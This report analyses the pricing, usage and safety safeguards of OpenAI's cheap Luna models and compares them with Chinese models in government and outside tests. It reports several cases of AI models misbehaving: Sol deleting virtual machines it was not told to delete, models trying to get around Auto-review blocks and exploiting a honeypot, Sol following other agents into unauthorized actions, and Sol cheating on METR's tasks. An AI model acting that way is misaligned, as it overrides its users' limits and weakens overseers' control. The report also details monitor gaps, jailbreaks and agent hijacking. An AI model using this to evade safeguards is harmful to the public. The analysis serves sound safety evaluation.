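The October figures come from Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), and the November figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Chu writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and Yicai is a Chinese business outlet. Both outlets have reason to emphasize Chinese success, but the data comes from OpenRouter. The national totals apparently cover only the highest-ranked models, since they add up to much less than the platform's total.

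Users moving to GPT-6 Luna can explain at most part of GPT-5.6 Luna's fall in the ranking. The fifth-ranked model in October processed 8.28 trillion tokens, and both versions of Luna ranked below it, so together they processed less than 16.6 trillion. GPT-5.6 Luna alone had processed 18.2 trillion a month earlier, when the whole platform was smaller.

GPT-6 Luna lost share even though OpenAI charged half as much for it as for its predecessor, which Artificial Analysis found about as capable overall. This is the best available evidence against the idea that a low price keeps users. However, DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash on September 10, with a better score on DeepSWE and cheaper cached input, so Luna might have lost even more share without the cut.

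OpenRouter's figures also leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI. A developer who tried Luna on OpenRouter, liked it and opened an OpenAI account would look like a lost user. The same problem affects the figures for DeepSeek, which also sells its models directly.

Token counts can exaggerate how much a model matters commercially. V4.1 Flash processed about a trillion tokens in its first 24 hours on OpenRouter. If 90% of them were cached, those 900 billion tokens would have cost customers only $5,400 at the market price Yicai Global gives, about 0.6 cents per million. Yicai Global also notes that Chinese developers have trouble turning their lead in traffic into revenue, and that foreign models remain highly competitive for valuable work.

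### Cheaper tokens are no longer bringing in much more money

Labs that cut prices often hope customers will use so many more tokens that the lab earns more in total. This hope draws on the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who observed that more efficient coal engines led to more coal use because people found more uses for the engines.

Price cuts on OpenRouter increased use much more in the spring than later in the year. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports OpenRouter's measure of price elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. It fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth, up to November 16. At 1.2, a 10% price cut raises use by about 12%, so total spending barely changes. In the latest four weeks, paid token use rose by 39% and spending stayed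 flat.

These figures cover all paid models on OpenRouter, so they don't show how Luna's customers responded, and they exclude subscriptions and direct purchases from labs. But they suggest that another round of price cuts would bring the industry less new revenue than the earlier ones did. A single lab can still gain by taking customers from others, until the others cut their prices too, as Anthropic did in October.

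*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, which used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, found that the leading models and developers changed often, and that open models cost 90% less than closed ones of comparable intelligence. A closed model can therefore become much cheaper and still cost more than a comparable open one, so many of its customers must be staying for reasons other than price.

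### What is known about businesses

There is less public evidence about larger companies, which often buy directly from a lab or through a cloud provider. Xiong Wei, an analyst at UBS Securities in China, told Yicai that some leading information technology companies had begun to consider Chinese open models, and that this trend accelerated in May and June. This is an analyst's impression of the months before OpenAI's cuts. Futurum's survey on open-weight models doesn't show whether OpenAI kept these customers either, since a company can run an open-weight model and still pay OpenAI.

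OpenAI's July announcement quotes Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, an OpenAI customer. Catasta called Luna "the closest we've come to intelligence too cheap to meter" and said it made possible uses that Replit hadn't expected to build for a long time. OpenAI chose this testimonial and published it on the day of the cut, before anyone could know whether customers would stay. It suggests that a lower price can lead a customer to do more with OpenAI, but not that Replit would otherwise have left.

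The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. This doesn't show whether the price cuts kept customers, because OpenAI could have gained or lost customers and still had the same revenue.

Suppose 100 businesses like the one in the example each paid $440 a month for GPT-5.6 Luna, or $44,000 in total. After they switch to GPT-6 Luna, the same work costs each of them $200. OpenAI would still receive $44,000 if all 100 stayed and used 2.2 times as many tokens, or if half left and the other half used 4.4 times as many. If all 100 stayed and used no more than before, revenue would fall to $20,000 even though no customer had left.

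The revenue total also includes ChatGPT subscriptions and more expensive models, which could rise or fall for other reasons. No one knows what OpenAI would have earned at the old prices. If customers were about to leave for DeepSeek or Claude, flat revenue might be a good result. To show whether customers stayed, OpenAI would have to publish how many of its pre-July customers were still buying months later, and how much they were using.

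## Which safeguards OpenAI's cheapest model, Luna, received

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026, it treated the flagship Sol, the mid-priced Terra and the low-priced Luna as High capability in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI had never before treated the smaller, faster models in a family as High capability in any category. Luna therefore needed safeguards against severe harm before release, regardless of its price.

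OpenAI first offered the three models to a small group of trusted partners on June 26. It limited access at the US government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Luna's predecessor among OpenAI's fast models, GPT-5.5 Instant, became ChatGPT's default for everyone, including free users, on May 5 (MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026)). Luna replaced it as the default for free users in August, so its safeguards now affect many people who have never paid OpenAI.

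### What Luna shares with Sol

OpenAI trained all three models to refuse biological, chemical and hacking requests that its policies forbid, and to resist jailbreaks. It trained the biology refusals separately from the classifiers that detect dangerous biology, so that a prompt that gets past one safeguard should be less likely to get past the other.

All three models also have the same kind of two-stage monitoring as ChatGPT's earlier biology safeguards. A fast classifier flags the topic, then a slower reasoning model determines whether to block the answer. The system scans every conversation and covers chemistry and hacking as well as biology.

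If someone asks Luna how vaccines work, the first stage flags the topic and the second lets the answer through. If the same person asks for help with a failed experiment on a respiratory virus, the first stage flags that too, but the second can block the answer even if Luna would have given it. OpenAI deliberately made the monitor stricter than the models' own refusals for some "dual-use" work, which could serve either research or an attack.

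On a set of difficult examples, the two monitoring stages together caught 94.8% of the risky biology and 80.6% of the risky hacking. In a separate test without monitoring, Luna gave an unsafe answer to 5.4% of severe biology requests. If the model and the monitoring failed independently, about 0.3% of such requests would get past both (5.4% × the 5.2% that monitoring missed). The real figure could be much higher for a skilled attacker, who would look for prompts that get past both at once. OpenAI gives one set of monitoring results for the whole model family, so it's unclear how well they describe Luna.

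OpenAI can also act against individual accounts. When its monitoring flags an account often enough, automated systems and sometimes people review it. OpenAI can then tighten the blocking for that account, restrict its access to advanced biology or hacking help, or ban it. Acting against one person is harder when Luna runs inside another company's product, because one developer's account may carry requests from thousands of people. Developers can attach an identifier to each person's requests, which lets OpenAI act against one user without cutting off the whole product. OpenAI describes these identifiers as optional, so some developers may not use them.

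People with a legitimate need for riskier help can apply for it through one program for life science organizations or another for security professionals. OpenAI still monitors members' use and blocks the most dangerous requests.

### The classifiers that Luna lacks

For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which monitor the numbers a model computes as it processes text (its activations) instead of the text itself. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to particular subjects, which could help the classifiers detect disguised requests. If someone asks for instructions in an invented code, a classifier that reads only text may miss the subject, but the model has to represent it internally to answer.

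OpenAI uses these classifiers in two ways, one of which is in the first stage of monitoring. At that stage, Sol and Terra have both the new kind of topic classifier and the ordinary kind, and either can send a conversation to the second stage. Luna has only the ordinary kind, so there is one fewer chance to catch a disguised request.

In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers also monitor Sol's and Terra's internal activity as the models generate answers. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer before the user sees more. A separate check then determines whether the content is harmful, and the system blocks the answer or lets it continue.

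Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune activation classifiers separately for each one and couldn't simply have copied Sol's onto Luna. The extra work is a plausible reason to leave them off a cheap model, but the reason OpenAI gives is that it matched the safeguards to each model's abilities.

### Do Luna's abilities justify the difference?

OpenAI's explanation mostly fits the hacking results. On its "capture the flag" challenges, Luna did better than GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, but worse than GPT-5.5. On ExploitGym, where a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Luna was close to GPT-5.4, Terra was close to GPT-5.5, and Sol did better than all of them.

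OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which covers new versions of Sol and Luna, reports similar results on simulated networks. A near-final version of the new Luna completed attacks in 8 of 13 scenarios, one fewer than GPT-5.4. Sol completed 10 of the 12 for which it had results.

OpenAI had also rated GPT-5.4 High in cybersecurity and released it without activation classifiers, which were new with GPT-5.6. If the older protections were good enough for GPT-5.4 in March, it's consistent to use them for a model of similar ability in July.

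But the same reasoning would have exempted Terra from activation classifiers, and Terra got them. Its hacking scores were close to those of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had also launched without them. OpenAI therefore raised its standard for the two more expensive models and kept the old one for Luna. It may have had a good reason for this, but it hasn't published the level of ability at which a model needs the new classifiers.

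Luna also costs much less than GPT-5.4 did, so the same skill is cheaper to use. In the network tests, OpenAI counted a scenario as a success if the model completed it at least once in 16 trials. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 trials (1 − 0.99<sup>16</sup>), but about a 63% chance in 100. A model that fails such a test could therefore still be useful to someone who can afford to keep trying. Account monitoring partly addresses this, since an account that tries the same attack 100 times is easier to notice than one that tries it once.

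The argument based on ability is weaker in biology than in hacking. In August, Sol and Luna each exceeded OpenAI's warning thresholds on three of the four tests for High capability. Luna scored slightly higher than Sol on one of them, the tacit knowledge test (83.0%). That score counts refusals as correct answers, so some of it may reflect caution rather than knowledge. Still, the two models' test results were closer in biology than in hacking, and OpenAI made the same decision about activation classifiers for both fields.

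### Retrying a blocked prompt on a weaker model

OpenAI lets users retry blocked prompts on a less capable model because Sol's hacking safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier models' safeguards did.

Offering a retry on a weaker model seems odd at first, because it gives someone whose prompt was just blocked another chance to get an answer. The retry is only useful if the weaker model answers some prompts that Sol's safeguards block.

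Whether that is a problem depends on how much the weaker model can do. A programmer whose ordinary debugging request looks like an attack still gets an answer, but a real attacker also gets help, from a model that is worse at hacking. This is a reasonable tradeoff for cybersecurity, where the models differ a lot. It would make less sense for biology if the fallback were Luna, since Luna's test results there are closer to Sol's.

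OpenAI doesn't name the fallback models in the system card. If Luna is one of them, the two monitoring stages still check a retried prompt, but activation classifiers no longer do. OpenAI also doesn't report how often the weaker fallback model gives a harmful answer to a prompt that the safeguards had correctly blocked on Sol.

### Luna refuses well but is less careful

OpenAI ran many of its safety tests on all three models. These results are for the models alone, without the monitoring:

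| Share of cases, in % | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biology requests handled safely | 94.3 | 95.0 | 94.6 |
| Dual-use biology requests handled safely | 91.1 | 91.1 | 92.6 |
| Harmless biology requests not refused | 98.9 | 97.8 | 98.9 |
| Prompt injections resisted in search and function calls | 91.0 | 94.6 | 89.7 |
| User's changes not overwritten | 83 | 81 | 73 |
| Task done correctly and changes not overwritten | 44 | 37 | 32 |

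Luna handled dangerous biology requests about as safely as Sol, without refusing more harmless ones. The differences are too small to show that Luna was safer. All three models did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on severe biology requests (95.8%), so the small decline wasn't specific to Luna. On hacking requests taken from real use, Luna and Sol scored nearly the same (0.986 and 0.981). These results suggest that OpenAI's safety training carried over to its cheapest model.

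Resistance to prompt injection did not consistently rise with price either. Attacks hidden in search results and function calls (a model's requests to outside software) succeeded 10.3% of the time against Luna, 9.0% against Sol and 5.4% against Terra. In a simpler test, with attacks hidden in connected apps, all three models resisted at least 99.9% of attacks.

Luna did clearly worse when safety depended on doing a difficult task carefully. In one test, a coding agent had to finish its work while someone else's changes appeared in the same files. Luna failed to preserve those changes 27% of the time, compared with 17% for Sol. It preserved the changes and also completed its own task correctly in only about a third of cases. OpenAI also found that larger models tended to make fewer factual errors.

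A small model can learn to recognize a request for a weapon because such requests often resemble ones it saw in training. Avoiding damage to a colleague's work is harder, because the model has to keep track of many files and notice an unexpected change. Luna's refusal rates are therefore a poor guide to how safely it will act as an agent. A company that gives Luna access to important files should keep backups and limit what it can delete.

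The largest gap among OpenAI's tests of forbidden content was for gore, where Luna avoided a violation 58.5% of the time and Sol 70.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 80.0%. ChatGPT has extra protections against gore for users OpenAI believes are under 18, but these results don't include them.

### Tests that OpenAI reported only for Sol

All those tests used prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they were difficult, so they don't show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. To estimate that for Sol, OpenAI used deployment simulation, in which Sol wrote a new final answer to real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and an automated system labeled the results. OpenAI predicted that Sol would produce about as many violations overall as GPT-5.5, but that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. It evaluated only Sol this way, so the card has no similar forecast for Luna.

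In a related OpenAI simulation of coding work inside the company, Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In one case from actual internal use, a user allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI linked such behavior partly to Sol's greater persistence. These results don't show whether Luna, a less capable model, would do this less often because it gives up sooner or more often because it makes more mistakes.

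OpenAI also tested how well another model can detect bad behavior by Sol from reading Sol's written reasoning, but it didn't report those results for Luna. It tested whether Sol and Terra, but not Luna, could change their reasoning on request, which might help a model hide something from a monitor.

Five outside organizations also tested Sol: SecureBio; METR; Irregular, a security company; the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body; and Apollo Research, which looks for models that deceive or scheme. The findings below come from OpenAI's summaries of their work.

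| Organization | What it studied | Main finding about Sol |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology | Could substantially help some people, including lab experts with little computing experience |
| Irregular | Hacking | Solved 19 of 197 challenges that required finding and exploiting unknown flaws |
| UK AISI | Hacking, sabotage and monitoring | Completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts |
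| METR | Long software tasks | Cheated so often that METR couldn't measure its ability reliably |
| Apollo Research | Deception and scheming | No evidence of substantially more risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models |

Sol's results are quite informative about the most Luna can do, and OpenAI used them to rule out the Critical level for hacking. Sol couldn't produce a complete, working attack of that severity on well-protected real software, and Luna did worse on the hacking tests both models took, so Luna probably couldn't either. Google made the same kind of inference for Gemini 3 Flash, but OpenAI had the advantage of having tested both models on some of the relevant skills.

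They are much less informative about how Luna behaves. METR found that Sol often cheated, but that doesn't show whether Luna cheats more or less. UK AISI found that a monitor could catch Sol's bad behavior much more reliably if it read the model's reasoning than if it saw only its actions. The same monitor might work worse on Luna if Luna's reasoning revealed less than Sol's.

OpenAI also published jailbreak results for Sol but no equivalent figures for Luna. Its automated search found a jailbreak that worked across many hacking tasks without making Sol noticeably worse at them. The jailbreak initially got through Sol's complete safeguards on 10% of tasks, and on none after OpenAI made changes. Luna should also benefit from improvements to the shared monitor, but it can't benefit from those to the activation classifiers.

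UK AISI also tested OpenAI's safeguards and found broadly usable hacking jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. It expected more testing to find others. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it received before launch, and because it runs Luna on its own servers, it can keep working on fixes after launch.

### What later tests showed about Luna's behavior

OpenAI filled part of this gap on September 22, 75 days after Luna's public release, by adding an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The appendix covers the new GPT-6 Sol and Luna and compares them with the GPT-5.6 models.

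One test concerned Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands and can block them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a block in 7.3% of runs and Luna in 4.3%. In most of these attempts, the model just tried a similar command, which the blocking message prohibited. Each model exploited gaps in the reviewer's setup in 0.3% of runs.

The models differed more in the second test. OpenAI gave them very difficult hacking problems and included a honeypot, a tempting target they were supposed to leave alone. With the usual hacking safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the honeypot in 59.6% of cases and Luna in 19.7%. Sol succeeded in almost nine out of ten attempts, and Luna in about half.

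Luna, the cheap model, behaved better than the flagship in these tests. This may be because it was less persistent, or less able to see that the forbidden route was possible, rather than because it was more willing to follow the rules. The results still count against the idea that a cheaper model must behave worse. But OpenAI designed the tests to provoke bad behavior, and they don't estimate how often Luna would misbehave in ordinary use. People had been using Luna for more than two months by the time OpenAI published the results.

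### Luna becomes the free model

On August 6, OpenAI made Luna the default model for free ChatGPT users and gave them unlimited text chats, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Plus and Pro subscribers got an updated Sol. Free users could also press a "Think" button to make the model reason more about hard questions.

OpenAI released a new version of Luna for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Codex and ChatGPT Work, its products for coding and office tasks, kept the version that developers had received in July. OpenAI rated the new version High in the same two areas as the July version and gave it the same safeguards, so free users also had a model covered by the two-stage monitor but not by activation classifiers.

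OpenAI tested the new version of Luna separately, which matters because an update can change a model's behavior. Luna handled 93.7% of severe biology requests safely, compared with 95.4% for the new Sol. For dual-use requests, the figures were 92.8% and 94.5%. Luna had been slightly ahead on both in July, and it fell behind mostly because Sol improved.

Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model free users had before, Luna cut the rate of factual errors by more than 60% on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, and by about 30% on two other sets of questions. Sol, the model for subscribers, cut it by about 60% on all three sets.

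OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the PDF version of the August report, shows Luna doing worse than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant in long simulated conversations about self-harm, in which a difficult user pressures the model. Luna's replies complied with OpenAI's policies 91.1% of the time, compared with 96.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant. Sol did slightly worse than Luna, and OpenAI called Sol's decline statistically significant. OpenAI said that trials with real users hadn't shown an increase in undesirable responses, and that it would keep monitoring.

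OpenAI also published tests with stricter standards for teenagers, many of whom presumably use the free version. Luna met the standard on 81.0% of difficult prompts about eating disorders, compared with 63.5% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. On age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, it scored 85.7%, compared with 72.5%. OpenAI described some of the results as gains but said it found no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 versions, so the gains may be smaller than they appear.

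These tests don't fully describe what free users got. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which it said represents most use, so they don't show how Luna behaves after someone presses "Think". The hacking tests used near-final versions of the models. OpenAI said it added no training meant to improve hacking between those versions and the final ones, so a large difference is unlikely. OpenAI also wrote that both models resisted prompt injection about as well as earlier ones, but its table has a score only for Sol.

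Unlimited free chats also make the model's refusals and the real-time monitor more important. Against a determined attacker, these safeguards matter more than the threat of a ban, because someone looking for a jailbreak can try many variations without paying and open another free account if banned. OpenAI can still combine evidence from many conversations on one account, but that works best against people who don't switch accounts.

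### GPT-6 Luna: better refusals, the same monitoring

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna on September 22 and again treated it as High in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that it had given GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors, which implies that the new Luna also lacks activation classifiers.

GPT-6 Luna handled 98.5% of severe biology requests safely, up from 94.6% for the July version of GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna and Sol had been about equal in the previous generation, but GPT-6 Sol improved more, to 99.8%. GPT-6 Luna also wrongly refused 4.2% of harmless biology requests, up from 1.1%.

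OpenAI also tested the models with prompts that automated attackers had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The table shows how often each model resisted these prompts without help from the monitoring system.

| Attacks resisted, in % | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8 | 73.8 | 85.8 | 97.3 |
| Biology, severe | 10.3 | 73.0 | 81.3 | 98.2 |
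| Violence, moderate | 21.6 | 77.0 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Violence, severe | 48.3 | 89.3 | 90.5 | 98.3 |
| Hacking | 59.0 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 91.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored very poorly partly because the attackers had designed the prompts to beat models of its generation, so comparing models within the GPT-6 family is fairer. More than a quarter of the severe biology attacks got past GPT-6 Luna's own refusals, compared with fewer than one in fifty for Astra, the most expensive model. Luna did better than GPT-6 Sol against hacking attacks, but OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing too much overall.

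These results strengthen the case for adding activation classifiers to Luna, at least for biology. A second safeguard is most useful where the first fails most often, and Luna is easier to jailbreak on biology than Sol.

One argument against adding them is that GPT-6 Luna seems weaker at biology than Sol. It scored 69.2% on the tacit knowledge test, compared with Sol's 79.2%, and 34.9% on fixing mistakes in published lab procedures, compared with Sol's 44.4%. But on virology troubleshooting it scored 49.1%, close to Sol's 50.6% and well above the expert threshold of 31%. An attacker who jailbreaks Luna would get a less useful assistant than Sol, but OpenAI still doesn't consider Luna harmless.

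GPT-6 Luna's lighter safeguards are easier to justify for hacking. On recently disclosed security flaws, which the models were less likely to have seen in training, Luna produced no working attacks, while Sol succeeded up to 5.5% of the time and Astra up to 31.5%.

OpenAI didn't test GPT-6 Luna for Critical biological abilities, such as designing new pathogens. It said this wasn't necessary because Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests for High capability. That's probably right, but those tests measure lab troubleshooting, not design, and a lower score on one doesn't guarantee a lower score on the other. GPT-6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on two of the four tests but did better on two design-related tests, one on viral shells and one on how coronaviruses enter cells. The differences were small, and both models were below the Critical thresholds.

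GPT-6 Luna's behavior as an agent also improved. It never tried to exploit the honeypot. In another test, the models could find a message board where other apparent AI agents encouraged them to take unauthorized actions. Luna never tried to communicate with these agents, while GPT-6 Sol did in 26% of cases and carried out the unauthorized action in 11%. OpenAI counted only the cases where a model had found the board, which Luna did 76% of the time and the other models at least 96% of the time.

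GPT-6 Luna doesn't appear to have the costly monitoring that OpenAI runs when customers use Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this monitoring as an extra layer of protection against misbehavior by the model itself. The monitor checks for problems such as an agent moving private data without permission, and it can pause many conversations when it detects a serious one, though it doesn't cover one older interface. GPT-6 Sol doesn't appear to have it either, so OpenAI seems to reserve it for models with Critical hacking ability rather than leave it off only its cheapest model. Luna behaved well in tests, which makes the omission less worrying, but a developer who runs thousands of cheap Luna agents at once will have to watch for rare failures without this monitor.

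## How cheap American models compare with Chinese rivals in government tests

If Luna's low price keeps a customer from moving to DeepSeek, that improves safety only if DeepSeek's models are less safe. On September 30, 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published a comparison suggesting they were. DeepSeek's models were far easier to jailbreak, and agents built on them far easier to hijack. CAISI has since tested newer Chinese models and found a smaller gap in some areas, but has published very little about the safeguards of cheap American models.

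### The 2025 tests of DeepSeek

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models (GPT-5, the low-priced GPT-5 mini, the open-weight gpt-oss, and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the developers' services. That can only be true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of the other three.

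In the jailbreak test, CAISI used a common jailbreak technique to send the models openly malicious requests, such as asking for help with phishing or malware. In the hijacking test, an agent working on an ordinary task in a simulated environment came across hidden instructions to do something harmful. CAISI had run a similar experiment before the DeepSeek evaluation. It used AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich that gives agents simulated tools for office work, travel, Slack and banking, and added attacks such as phishing and running untrusted code.

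The table combines CAISI's main jailbreak result with two hijacking results, one from Ticong and one from Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Answered malicious requests after a jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Hijacked agent tried to send out two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |
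| Hijacked agent wrote phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading American model) |

On average, agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents based on American frontier models, even though CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

The hijacking result matters more to most businesses than the jailbreak result. A company whose employees don't ask for malware may not care much whether a model would write it, but it could still have its passwords stolen if a stranger's email hijacks its agent.

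### What the averages hide

CAISI's summary doesn't give separate safeguard scores for GPT-5 mini or gpt-oss. It compares DeepSeek with American "reference models" on jailbreaks and with "frontier models" on hijacking, and the "frontier models" may not include the cheap ones. The 12-fold difference is therefore good evidence about GPT-5 and Opus 4, but not about the models that compete with DeepSeek on price.

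The jailbreak results are a little more informative. Ticong reports that American models complied in 5% to 12% of tests and DeepSeek's models in 95% to 100%. CAISI's figures, 8% and 94%, apparently use a slightly different measure. If Ticong's American range covers every American model that CAISI tested, even the weakest of them resisted jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's.

Hartford, who criticized the evaluation in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called gpt-oss-120b "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gave no test results. In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss scored high on resisting known jailbreaks, but users soon found new ones.

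CAISI published separate ability scores for gpt-oss in December 2025, when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It didn't report any safeguard tests for Kimi.

| Tasks solved, in % | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (CVE-Bench) | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Hacking (Cybench) | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
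| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

gpt-oss did worse than V3.1 on everything in the table except hacking. A business choosing an open model for ordinary programming had a good reason to prefer the Chinese models, while an attacker choosing between gpt-oss and V3.1 might have preferred gpt-oss. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the American model was the safer product in every respect.

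The adoption figures are mixed too. In its first month, gpt-oss had more than 20 times as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as Kimi K2 Thinking had in its first month. But V3.1 handled 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model in CAISI's comparison (presumably gpt-oss) handled in its first month.

### Cost per solved task

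CAISI also reported that an American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-5 mini. This result supports the argument for selling cheap models, because a customer could have stayed with OpenAI and saved money.

CAISI measured the cost of completing a task, not the list price per token. A model with a higher list price can cost less per task, as with Luna and V4.1 Flash.

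By May 2026, when CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the cost comparison had mostly reversed. To find a fair American comparison, CAISI excluded models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. That left only GPT-5.4 mini, another of OpenAI's small models. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

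The two models' prices show why the result varied so much between benchmarks.

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

If a coding agent reads 50,000 new tokens and a million cached ones and writes 20,000, the task costs 17.1 cents with DeepSeek's V4 Pro and 20.3 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro is cheaper here even though DeepSeek charges more than twice as much for new input. If V4 Pro needed 30,000 output tokens for the same task, it would cost 20.6 cents, slightly more than GPT-5.4 mini.

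CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved. This keeps the comparison fair, but it leaves out money spent on failed attempts. The omission probably matters little here because the two models had similar success rates.

DeepSeek is also cheaper in figures from Artificial Analysis. The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* gives a cost of about 3 cents for V4 Flash, 86 cents for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $1.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The article says these figures cover a whole test suite, but they are presumably averages per task. Artificial Analysis later put GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model, at about 7 cents per task, so it seems to cost more than V4 Flash, though it may also be more capable.

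So CAISI's 2025 cost result is no longer a good reason to expect customers to stay with American models.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI published its most detailed safeguard tests since 2025 in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. CAISI found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from the previous December.

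GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's 2025 models had. CAISI put agents in a simulated workspace with email, a calendar and documents, and tried 31 publicly known attacks. For each model and situation, it first found the attack that worked best, then used that one in the real test. None of the attacks chosen this way hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood the attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one harmful task and one place to hide the instructions, so it's weaker evidence about hijacking in general.

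The results on misuse were mixed. CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious hacking requests and tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with the most effective jailbreak, which also tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks without an obviously malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models.

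*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 also helps with hacking. The model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

The original gpt-oss, an American model, also never refused hacking challenges in OpenAI's tests. The American models that stop such work often do so with help from classifiers that run on the provider's servers. Published weights from any country don't include those classifiers.

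CAISI compared GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus, all expensive models. It didn't include a Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash or OpenAI mini model. Its 2026 tests therefore provide even less evidence than its 2025 tests about how much safer a customer is choosing a cheap American model over a Chinese one.

### Tests by other organizations

A public hacking competition allows a better comparison because it included Claude Haiku 4.5. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user in its final answer.

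| Model | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

Haiku resisted hijacking a little less well than Anthropic's flagship but about four times better than DeepSeek's V3.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an expensive American model, did worst of all 13, so a customer who switched from it to DeepSeek to save money might have become somewhat safer from hijacking. The organizers found that the developer's training methods seemed to matter more than the model's general ability.

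The comparison between Haiku and V3.1 isn't perfectly even. Haiku could reason before answering and V3.1 couldn't, which may have helped Haiku. When the organizers reran successful attacks against Kimi K2, 30% worked on the version that reasons first and 35% on the version that doesn't. V3.1 also couldn't be tested on the scenarios that required reading screenshots. The attackers knew more about each conversation than most real attackers would, so the percentages are more useful for ranking models than for predicting how often real attacks succeed.

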